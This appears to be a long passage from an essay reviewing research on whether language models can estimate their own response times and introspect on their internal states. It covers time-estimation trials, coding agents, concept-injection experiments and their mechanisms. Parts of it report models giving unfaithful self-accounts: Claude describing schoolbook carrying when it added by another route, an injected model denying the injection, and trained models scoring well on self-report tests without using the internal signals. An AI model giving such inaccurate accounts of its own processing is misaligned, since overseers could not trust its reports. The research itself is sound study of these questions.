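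The table shows each model's estimates divided by the actual times, so that 1 would be exactly right, and the correlation between the two.

| Model | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Correlation (main text) | Correlation (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

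Only the two OpenAI models overestimated how long they took by a factor of four to seven, although Garikaparthi writes in the abstract that models in general do. The open models' estimates were more often too low. Qwen3's ratio of estimated to actual time, 0.78, is described in the appendix as an overestimate but is an underestimate. A few very high estimates raised Qwen3's mean ratio to 2.66.

The correlations for the open models also differ between the main text and the appendix, without explanation. With 68 tasks, none of those four values is reliably different from zero, so the conclusion is the same either way, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. OLMo's estimates were 1.79 times the actual time on easy tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. A model that gave nearly the same estimate for every task would produce this pattern.

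Dividing GPT-5's estimates by 6.11 would not reliably correct them, because it doesn't always overestimate by the same factor. The correlation between its estimates and its actual times is 0.55, so even the best straight-line correction would account for only 30 percent of the variation in those times.

That correlation doesn't require any sense of time. Latency depends mostly on the number of output tokens, and an essay obviously needs more of them than a "hello world" program. If the essay takes 1,000 tokens and the program 20, then at 50 tokens a second they take 20 seconds and 0.4 seconds. A model that predicts two minutes for the essay and five seconds for the program is far off on both but ranks them correctly, and multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. Garikaparthi also thinks that GPT-5 has probably learned which task descriptions lead to long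 responses, which would be self-inference. To check, he could have asked a different model to estimate GPT-5's times. If its estimates were equally good, there would be no reason to think GPT-5 has special access to its own speed.

### Harder-sounding tasks that finish sooner

A model that can't accurately estimate its speed in seconds might still predict which of two tasks will take it longer. When Garikaparthi tried random pairs, the models got nearly all of them right, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. He then chose 26 pairs that were more difficult to order. In 11 of them, the task he had rated as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 got only 2 of these 11 right, while GPT-4o got 6 and the two open models got 5 each.

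One pair matched a task on a medical report, rated hard, with a short story, rated easy. The medical task took 15.1 seconds and the story 22.2. At 50 tokens a second, that would be about 755 and 1,110 tokens. Reading the report takes little time and the response can be short, while every extra sentence of the story adds tokens. A model that judges by difficulty picks the medical task as the slower one, because it involves technical language and mistakes would matter. Garikaparthi found the same pattern in the other pairs, where the harder task had a more constrained output and the easier one was more open-ended.

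The prompts only described the tasks, so GPT-5 must have formed its own impression of their difficulty. Judging by difficulty works for most of the 68 tasks, since Garikaparthi's difficulty levels roughly follow the actual times. This is how GPT-5 could do well on random pairs but score only 18 percent on pairs chosen as exceptions to this pattern. That score does not mean that it usually gets the order wrong.

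The evidence that GPT-5 did worse than guessing is also fairly weak. A model that guessed would get two or fewer of the 11 pairs right with probability

$$P(X \le 2) = \frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2^{11}} = \frac{67}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

This one-sided test counts only unusually low scores. A two-sided test would double the figure to 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible because Garikaparthi designed the pairs to catch models that judge by difficulty. But he tested four models, and if all four had guessed independently, at least one would have scored this low about one time in eight.

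Some of the pairs were also nearly tied. Fixing a deadlock in a program took 8.3 seconds and writing a medium-length story took 8.4. In another pair, the harder task is listed at 3.85 seconds and the easier one at 3.72, which contradicts the order Garikaparthi used. He settled that order by a majority vote over six runs. Three of the 11 pairs differ by less than 5 percent, his own criterion for putting pairs in a separate "near-identical" group. If GPT-5's two correct answers were both among the other eight, guessing would do at least that badly about 14 percent of the time.

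FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. The swap usually needs only a line or two of code, so the response must have been unusually long or slow, which few people would have predicted from the task description.

### Estimates after the task

Estimating the time should be easier after a task than before it, because the model no longer has to predict how much it will write. Garikaparthi showed each model the task and its response and asked how long the response had taken to generate. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo's estimate of 30 seconds was close to the actual 27.

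Garikaparthi attributes OLMo's success to coincidence, because its estimates did not correlate with the actual times. But the correlation he cites, −0.06, is the same figure he gives for the estimates OLMo made before the tasks, and he reports no separate correlations for the other models' after-task estimates. The published prompt also has an ellipsis after the response, so the models may have seen only the beginning of the response and been unable to judge its length.

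He also tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o as agents, which carry out a task in several steps by running programs and editing files. The six tasks included building a web page and refactoring old code. GPT-5 completed each in 41 to 75 seconds, but its advance estimates were 5.9 to 26 times too long. After spending 67 seconds refactoring the code, it estimated that the task had taken about half an hour, 28 times the actual time.

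GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction. Four of its runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, but afterwards it estimated that they had taken roughly 6 to 31 seconds. Its advance estimates for the same runs were much better, at 0.4 to 2 times the actual time. The four runs probably hit a ten-minute limit, since they ended at nearly the same time and GPT-4o completed only two of the six tasks. If the agent spent most of that time waiting for a stalled program, the wait would have added almost no text to the transcript. A model that judged time by the length of the transcript would then give far too low an estimate, as GPT-4o did.

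### Feedback and longer reasoning

Garikaparthi tried to improve GPT-5's time estimates by telling it about a past error. GPT-5 first estimated its time on five tasks and completed them. Its estimates averaged 13.2 times the actual time. He then showed it the estimated and actual times for one task, such as 120 seconds and 28.8 seconds, and pointed out that its estimate was 4.2 times the actual time. On five new tasks, its estimates averaged 2.3 times the actual time.

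Part of this large apparent improvement may be due to the choice of tasks, because the new tasks were different and the first five had gone unusually badly. GPT-5's average ratio over all 68 tasks was 7.03. Its estimates for individual tasks were also still off by a factor of two to four. To improve, it may have needed only to know that a typical task takes about half a minute, which it could read in the prompt.

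In the reasoning-effort trial, GPT-5's median estimate was 7.78 times the actual time at minimal effort and 3.78 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to GPT-5 taking longer at high effort, which can lower the ratio without any improvement in its estimates. For example, if GPT-5 estimates 60 seconds for a task that takes 10 seconds at one setting and 20 at another, the ratio falls from 6 to 3.

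Turning on Qwen3-8B's optional thinking mode, in which it writes reasoning tokens, raised the correlation to 0.44 but lowered the median ratio from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi concludes that the model's estimates left out the time it spent thinking. Thinking mode used three to five times as many tokens, so if the estimates had stayed the same and response time had grown in proportion, the ratio would have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26. Either the estimates also rose, or the responses slowed down by less than the token counts suggest, perhaps because his limit of 2,048 tokens cut some of them short.

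### Coding agents in 2026

The tasks in these trials were mostly short, and the models are now old. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (2026), a LessWrong post from the MATS research programme, repeats the test with newer coding agents on tasks that can take hours. In the first experiment, the agents had to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex, predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5.

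Opus looks much more accurate, but both models tended to predict about an hour and a half whatever the task was. The researchers measured this by fitting the rule

$$\text{predicted time} \propto (\text{actual time})^{b}$$

where $b$ would be 1 for estimates that rise in proportion to the actual times, and 0 for a model that always gives the same figure. They found 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. When a task took Opus ten times as long as another, its estimate was therefore only about 1.7 times as high. Opus was right on average because its usual runtime happened to be close to its usual guess. On runs under 25 minutes, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5.

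On 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated the time it needed by a factor of about 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol by about 7. The errors were largest on short tasks and almost disappeared on some that took several hours. The estimates hardly differed between Claude Code and Codex, although GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code.

Garikaparthi suggests that models give human-scale durations. To test this on the newer models, the LessWrong researchers asked how long a task would take a skilled human professional, a frontier AI agent, or "you". Both models estimated that humans would take three to four times as long as they would themselves, so they do not simply repeat human durations. They seem to apply a general belief that AI agents are faster than people, without knowing how much faster. They estimated only slightly less time for themselves than for a frontier AI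 agent, as we would expect from self-inference.

The post also covers estimates made after the task, under five conditions that gave the model progressively less information. With a tool that returned the elapsed time, the agents were almost always right. With their ordinary tools they were off by a few percent, and without tools by slightly more. The estimates were much worse when the researchers sent a reconstructed transcript directly to the model, and the errors doubled when they also removed every mention of time.

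The good estimates therefore depended largely on clock readings in the text. Coding sessions contain many of these, such as file dates and messages like "Finished in 2.34s", and many agents searched their own transcripts for them. Estimates probably got worse with the reconstructed transcript because the reconstruction left something out. An exact copy would have given the model the same internal states, so the decline isn't evidence that the model lost an inner sense of duration.

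Transcript length correlated more closely with actual runtime than the agents' estimates did, at 0.91. After allowing for length, the estimates that agents made within their own sessions still correlated with runtime at 0.4. The researchers take this as a sign that agents track more than the number of tokens. That seems right, but those sessions still contained timestamps, which could explain the extra accuracy.

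### Which response took longer?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They argue that language models can, in some sense, perceive the passage of time by treating tokens as units of time. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same model had written both at the same speed.

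The models picked the longer response between 67 and 92 percent of the time. When the prompt included the token counts, accuracy rose to between 93 and 100 percent. Five of the six models were more accurate when they based their choice on the length of the text than when they based it on the difficulty of the content. GPT-5 may have judged by difficulty in Garikaparthi's 11 pairs, where it had no finished responses to compare.

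Wang and colleagues then added timestamps for the start and end of each response. In some trials they altered the timestamps so that the shorter response had taken longer, which made it the correct answer. With the token counts also in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B was right 40 percent of the time, the small Qwen2.5-7B 13 percent, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B 99 percent.

These skills are useful, but they don't require a model to perceive time, because the responses came from other chatbots and all the evidence was in the prompt. The experiment shows that models associate longer text with longer writing times, and that some rely on this association even when it conflicts with a clock.

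In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Every second counts right now!!!" to 2,017 questions. The models wrote 5.5 to 10.6 percent fewer tokens on average, depending on the question set, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the hardest set, QwQ-32B's average fell from 6,847 tokens to 6,332, which at 50 tokens a second would cut the wait from 137 seconds to 127. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may just associate "quick" with "brief". People in a hurry usually get short answers, so a model could learn to give them without connecting tokens to seconds.

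Their third experiment was a game in which a model had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded. Each token of reasoning used up simulated time, and the prompt gave the remaining seconds at every step. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less as the time ran down, but Qwen2.5-72B barely changed. On average, all four models wrote more per step in this game than in a version without a time limit. Some wrote in their reasoning that shorter answers would save time. QwQ-32B did so in 7 percent of its outputs in the standard game and 51 percent in a harder one, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. Because the prompt gave the remaining time, the experiment tested only whether models can respond to a clock.

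### Using the time they are given

Models often fail to use information about time even when they have it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied how agents decide whether to look something up again in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. An agent may need to recheck a share price after a minute, but not the radius of the Earth. The researchers wrote conversations with different time gaps before the last question, had people judge whether the agent should use a tool or answer directly, and kept the 3,016 cases where the right choice was clear.

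The score averages a model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so a model that always used the tool, or never did, would get 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55 percent, which is unsurprising because the text gave no indication of the gap. With timestamps, no model reached 65 percent, and most used tools more often in both kinds of case, when they should have done so in only one. Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4 percent of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts, so these models seem to have left the timestamps unused more often than they miscalculated with them.

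A general reminder to consider elapsed time made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but few others. Cheng and colleagues then trained several open models of up to 8 billion parameters to prefer the choices that people had made, and all of them improved greatly on new scenarios. Training can therefore teach a model to act on timestamps, but this is a different skill from estimating how long its own processing takes. The percentage reports that Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained also differ from self-timing, because they estimate progress rather than seconds.

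Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. When GPT-5.1 agents were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations. When they were also told the remaining time with every message, they reached a deal in 32 percent. They almost always reached one when the limit was on the number of messages instead, so they were able to negotiate.

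In this case, the agents could have worked out most of the elapsed time themselves. The prompt explained that the simulation timed each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. Negotiations without time updates averaged 627 words, or about 251 seconds of speech, while the average limit was 300 seconds. The agents therefore mainly lacked a running total, although generating the messages also took some of the time.

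Sehgal and colleagues later told the agents to keep such a total before each move. GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 1.7 to 35.7 percent, higher than the 23.7 percent it achieved with a countdown in the same batch. GPT-4.1 improved less than it did with a countdown, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help. A vague reminder that the deadline was approaching also worked better for GPT-5.1 than exact figures. An agent may know how much time is left and still fail to make concessions, so the low success rates don't directly measure how well the agents tracked time. The study also didn't test people, so we don't know how well they would do with a single mention of the deadline.

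### Seconds and other quantities

The evidence that models cannot sense clock time is fairly consistent. Without a clock in the text, their estimates follow the apparent difficulty of the task, the length of the text or a habitual figure, and they become much more accurate when clock readings are available. But an error in seconds doesn't reveal which part of the calculation went wrong. If we ignore the time needed to read the prompt,

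$$\frac{\text{estimated time}}{\text{actual time}} = \frac{\hat m}{m} \times \frac{\hat t}{t}$$

where $m$ and $t$ are again the number of output tokens and the time per token, and the hats mark the values implied by the model's estimate. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds and the model predicts 120. It may have judged the length correctly but assumed that each token takes six times as long as it does. Or it may have had the right speed in mind but expected to write 6,000 tokens. In the first case, it could have an accurate internal signal of length and still give a hopeless answer in seconds.

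Garikaparthi's phrase "zero temporal proprioception" is therefore reasonable for clock time but should not be applied to everything that happens inside a model. An experimenter could separate the two kinds of error by asking for a word count as well as a time. Even then, the answers would be little evidence of whether the model can report its uncertainty, or that it nearly chose a different answer, because neither can be measured by timing the model.

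Flamingo's claim doesn't depend on seconds either. It compares the model's speed on conflicting words with its speed on matching ones, so Garikaparthi's pairs of tasks are the closest parallel. A model whose answers followed apparent difficulty, as GPT-5's seem to have done on those tasks, would probably claim to be slower on conflicting words. For one-word answers from a model like Flamingo, that would almost certainly be wrong. Flamingo's denial would be closer to the truth, even if it was only a learned answer.

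## Do language models have any introspective access?

A model that is bad at estimating seconds might still have access to other facts about its own processing. Flamingo's denial, for example, could have come from an internal sign that word and colour were not competing. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models can report several kinds of internal state, but they disagree about the results and about what should count as introspection.

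### A model's guess at its own temperature

The sampling temperature is a setting for how random a model's output is. The final layer gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the best token scores 2 points higher than the second-best. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, it is about 55 times as probable, and at 1.5 only about 4 times. The program applies the temperature after the forward pass, so the temperature can affect later passes only through its effect on which tokens are chosen.

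Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. When they asked Google's Gemini models outright for their sampling temperature, the models usually denied having one. They had more success when they told Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from the sentence. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes that stampeded "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

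The temperature shaped the sentence, and the sentence led to the right answer, so Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection. Their definition excludes some reports. When Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They attribute this claim to imitation of human writers, because nothing in how the model produced the poem corresponds to reading aloud.

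Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could have judged the model's temperature setting from the elephant sentence. If someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly say that she has a fever, but so can everyone else in the room. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to give more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same effort. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person can feel but other people have to infer.

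Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this objection. They note that some philosophers think people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, so a strict demand for privileged access might exclude some human introspection too. They also point out that a reasoning model could write its test sentence in reasoning that the user doesn't see. Song and colleagues reply that an outsider could still prompt the model for such a sentence and judge it using the same amount of computation.

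Song and colleagues also ran the test on four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and in some prompts they specified that it should be factual or crazy. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, models that judged their own sentences did no better than other models that read the same sentences.

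However, neither group did better than a random baseline, so comparing them reveals little about which has better access. The poor accuracy does count against these models under the lighter definition, which also requires accurate reports. Comșa and Shanahan had deliberately used a version of Gemini whose output varied more with temperature, and a request for a crazy or factual sentence would hide much of that variation. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and a model can infer its temperature from its text when the text reveals it.

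The remaining dispute is about what purpose the concept of introspection should serve. Song and colleagues want self-reports that provide something an outside evaluator could not get as easily, while Comșa and Shanahan want a concept that applies to present-day models without implying consciousness. The first standard is stricter and more useful for judging a claim about speed. A model that subtracts two timestamps and reports the difference arguably meets the second, but it relies on the timestamps as a person relies on a thermometer to take their temperature.

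### Predicting one's own answers

A model might know things about its own behaviour that an outsider could not learn from examples of that behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model predicted it, which suggests that the first model used information not in the records. Comșa and Shanahan describe the effect as small and limited to short tasks.

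Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first model may have simulated itself, a possibility Binder and colleagues also noted. Suppose a user asks, "If I asked you for the capital of Illinois, what would be the second letter of your answer?" A model that would answer "Springfield" can work that out in the usual way and reply "p", while a model that would wrongly answer "Chicago" can reply "h". Each is right about itself and would be wrong about the other, but neither needs to examine its own processing. Simulating itself gives a model a real advantage over an outsider, which may extend to properties of the answer such as its length, but not to clock time.

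### Grammar, word prediction and delegated questions

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models that, unlike Binder's, had no special training in self-prediction. They used grammar and word prediction tasks, where researchers can directly measure the probability a model gives to any sentence or next word. For example, researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table" with its answer when asked which is grammatical. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's.

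*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the models did not show introspective access. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained why a model's judgements appeared to match its own probabilities better than those of other models. Two models with similar training will assign similar probabilities and make similar judgements, so judgements can match probabilities without introspection. This test is more relevant to Flamingo than Binder's is, because the probabilities arise in ordinary processing, as any interference between word and colour would, and nobody had trained the models to report them.

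A model's choices may reveal more than its statements. In the Delegate Game, described in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model can answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate. A model with a usable signal of uncertainty should hand over the questions it is least sure about. The study measures uncertainty by entropy, from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers $i$ outside the game:

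$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the model gives each of four answers a 25 percent probability, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one answer 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

After allowing for surface cues in the questions, the study found that decisions to delegate tracked this uncertainty more closely than the models' stated confidence did in most cases. In a simpler version without a teammate, a model could either pass or answer and gain or lose a point. The pattern was similar, but the decisions depended more on the question's objective difficulty, which an outsider could also judge. So some models seem to use an internal signal when they decide which questions to answer, though the signal is weak and only partly drives the decision. A model might likewise write more on a question that is hard for it and still output "That was easy."

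### An inaccurate account of addition

Models can also solve a problem correctly but describe their method wrongly. In the 2025 study that found an internal feature for AI biases, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude adds two numbers such as 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

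Claude's explanation accurately describes how to add, but not how Claude did the sum. Its training text would have contained many explanations of carrying and none of the method that formed inside it. The correct sum might persuade a reader that the explanation was also correct, but different processes produced them. Similarly, a model could name ink colours perfectly and then give a false description of how it ignored the words.

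### Injecting a concept

A more direct test of introspection changes an internal state and leaves the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its internal activity just before the reply, and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern $v$ to the model's state $h$ at one layer while it answered a question:

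$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the interference from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. None of the publicly available versions claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so their false-alarm rate was probably below 3 percent. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

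In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the processing before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the earlier internal state. Flamingo's claim would need a similar connection to its earlier processing.

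Most injections went undetected, though, and some of the failures resemble a false claim of being unaffected. After Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had clearly influenced the wording of the denial. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, affirmative answers rose from 20 to 42 percent with injection, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

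A denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, that the model detects 20 percent of the injections, and that it never raises a false alarm. If it answers "no", the probability of an injection is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

The denial lowers the probability only from 50 to 44 percent, whereas a "yes" would have raised it to 100. Even if Flamingo had detected interference as well as Opus 4.1 detected injections, its statement "I am not affected" would have been very weak evidence that it was unaffected.

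### Replications in open models

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result in models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen detected up to 53.9 percent of injections and Llama up to 31.7 percent, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-alarm rates of a few percent could have gone unnoticed.

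The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept, naming it correctly at most 13.9 percent of the time. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. When the models fail to identify the concept, they tend to guess a common, concrete word.

Their control questions show that even detection is not very specific. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one setting where it reported its own injection more often, Qwen still claimed 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 percent of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below the detection rate at the same setting, so a tendency to agree does not explain the whole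 effect there. But in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully accounted for the apparent detections in the small models they tested.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect an injection after it has ended. They injected a concept only while the program built the cache for the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. Any detection had to rely on the stored keys and values, which Flamingo could also have used. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with an injection and 0.2 percent without. When they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent.

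The route can therefore carry information that a model does not report by default, but there is no generally reliable way to elicit it. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In Qwen, the best result, 84 percent, came from putting meaningless filler text before a vague question. Asking one question in one wording, such as "How about you?", is a poor test of what a model can access.

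### How a model notices an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how Google's open model Gemma 3 27B detects injections in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Some of the model's internal features, which they call gates, push it towards answering "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to a particular kind of disturbance, which together weaken the gates and let the model answer "yes". When the researchers removed the internal direction behind the model's refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. They suspect that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses accurate reports as well as false ones.

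Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported detecting an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish these trials first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Flamingo had no such training, which suggests it would have been poor at reporting disturbances to its own processing.

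Asking a model where a disturbance occurred, rather than whether one occurred, avoids any bias towards answering "yes" or "no". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed an OLMo model's processing of one of nine numbered sentences and had it choose a number. The model, which had not been trained as an assistant, chose correctly 89.6 percent of the time at the best setting, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. But accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so this ability is fragile.

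The location of the disturbance was also very easy to find. Early in training, when the model was still guessing, a linear probe located it 98.3 percent of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time. Attention carries traces of a large disturbance to later tokens whether or not the network has learned anything, so a model that reports the location may only have learned to use an obvious trace. Rubin and colleagues note that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) likewise found that probes could recover information about an intervention when the models' own reports were unreliable.

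Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, identified part of the route from such a trace to the answer. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and had the model give the position or answer "none". Gemma 3 12B found the right position in 66 percent of the trials with an injection and answered "none" in 88 percent of those without one. They then redirected one or two attention heads (separate units of the attention step) from the injected position to another. The reported position tended to move too, though less consistently in Gemma than in the other two models. The reports therefore depended on an identifiable internal route, but that route was for positions, and its heads would not help a model report how difficult a question had been.

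### Introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting an injection amounts to introspection. In the usual experiment, an injected model is both tampered with and in an unusual state, so a correct "yes" could be a response to either. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its internal activity. The two models that had best reproduced Lindsey's result often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

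They also argue that introspection requires more than an accurate report. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside a model passed a threshold, and it would often be right without representing anything about its own state. They require a second-order process, in which the model represents facts about its own representations. Lindsey has a similar requirement, and acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet it.

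Zou and colleagues disagree that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They count a report as introspective access if an internal change causes it by an internal route and it is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Lederman and Mahowald compare anomaly detection with an influential account of human introspection, in which people correctly sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. Work in 2026 has made it harder to dismiss Lindsey's result as a peculiarity of Claude. It has also narrowed what the result shows, which is that some models can report that their processing has been disturbed, though they often can't say how.

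### Applying the standards to Flamingo's sentence

All of these standards first require the sentence to be accurate. It is nearly true of Flamingo's waiting time, but we don't know whether it is true of Flamingo's accuracy or processing.

Comșa and Shanahan's definition would be the easiest to satisfy. Flamingo's text included two correct colour answers, followed by "Well done!" If Flamingo correctly inferred from these that it copes well with conflicting words, its performance would have contributed to the claim through the text. An experimenter could test this by replacing the two answers with wrong ones and the praise with a correction. If Flamingo then reported being affected, its claim would depend at least partly on the earlier text. The text contained no similar record of waiting time.

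To meet Song and colleagues' standard, Flamingo would have to report its interference more accurately than an equally capable observer of the same conversation could. One sentence can't establish that, and neither can a correct report that a picture contained a conflict, because anyone can see the conflict. The experimenter could instead have Flamingo rate the interference after each of several hundred conflicting images, and have other models rate it from the same images and answers. Flamingo's ratings would need to predict its interference, measured by the probability it gave to the wrong colour each time, better than the other models' ratings did.

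Lindsey's criteria require an intervention. The experimenter would strengthen the wrong colour inside Flamingo while it processed the images, keep its two printed answers unchanged, and then ask "How about you?" If Flamingo's denial changed to an admission, and an equally strong but unrelated disturbance did not cause this change, an internal state would have influenced the claim without passing through the text. This result would also meet the definition of introspection used here. The criterion in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* would also require a search for computational structure shared by colour naming and the report.

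Singh and colleagues would still want evidence of the second-order process, because Flamingo might have learned to report difficulty whenever two colours are active at once. It would then be reacting to the colours without representing its own difficulty. The experimenter would therefore look for a component that registers the interference, and check that disabling it changes the report but leaves colour naming intact.

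### Why access to one state does not extend to speed

A language model may be able to introspect on some of its internal states and not others, because each kind of report needs an internal signal that varies with the state and a route from that signal to the words. In Lindsey's experiments, the ability to disown an inserted word was most sensitive to a different layer from the ability to detect an injected concept, which suggests that even these two abilities use different mechanisms. A model's success at detecting injected concepts is therefore little reason to expect it to detect interference, and no reason to expect it to detect clock speed, which leaves no internal signal.

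Interference leaves traces, but they are likely to be much fainter than an injection. Rubin and colleagues' best result came from a disturbance four times as large as the model's typical internal activity. A conflict between "yellow" and "green" is part of normal processing, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies might not respond to it at all. A state can also affect behaviour without appearing in a report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still detect where the model formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, its reports exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

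A model's sense that something is odd could lead it to make false claims about its speed. An injection adds one list of numbers to another, which takes almost no time, so an injected model runs at close to its normal speed. But if Qwen can respond to an injection by claiming to feel its hands, it might also agree that it is running slowly. That claim would be wrong even though it had an internal cause.

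Developers could train a model to report its own delays. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* gives some reason for optimism about training in general, since it found that faithful self-reports can emerge long after a model has learned the underlying decision, with some transfer between tasks. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models trained to report internal signals can score well without using those signals. When the researchers changed the signals directly, the reports did not change to match. A model trained on its own response times could similarly score well by memorising typical figures.

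## How do readers misread these answers?

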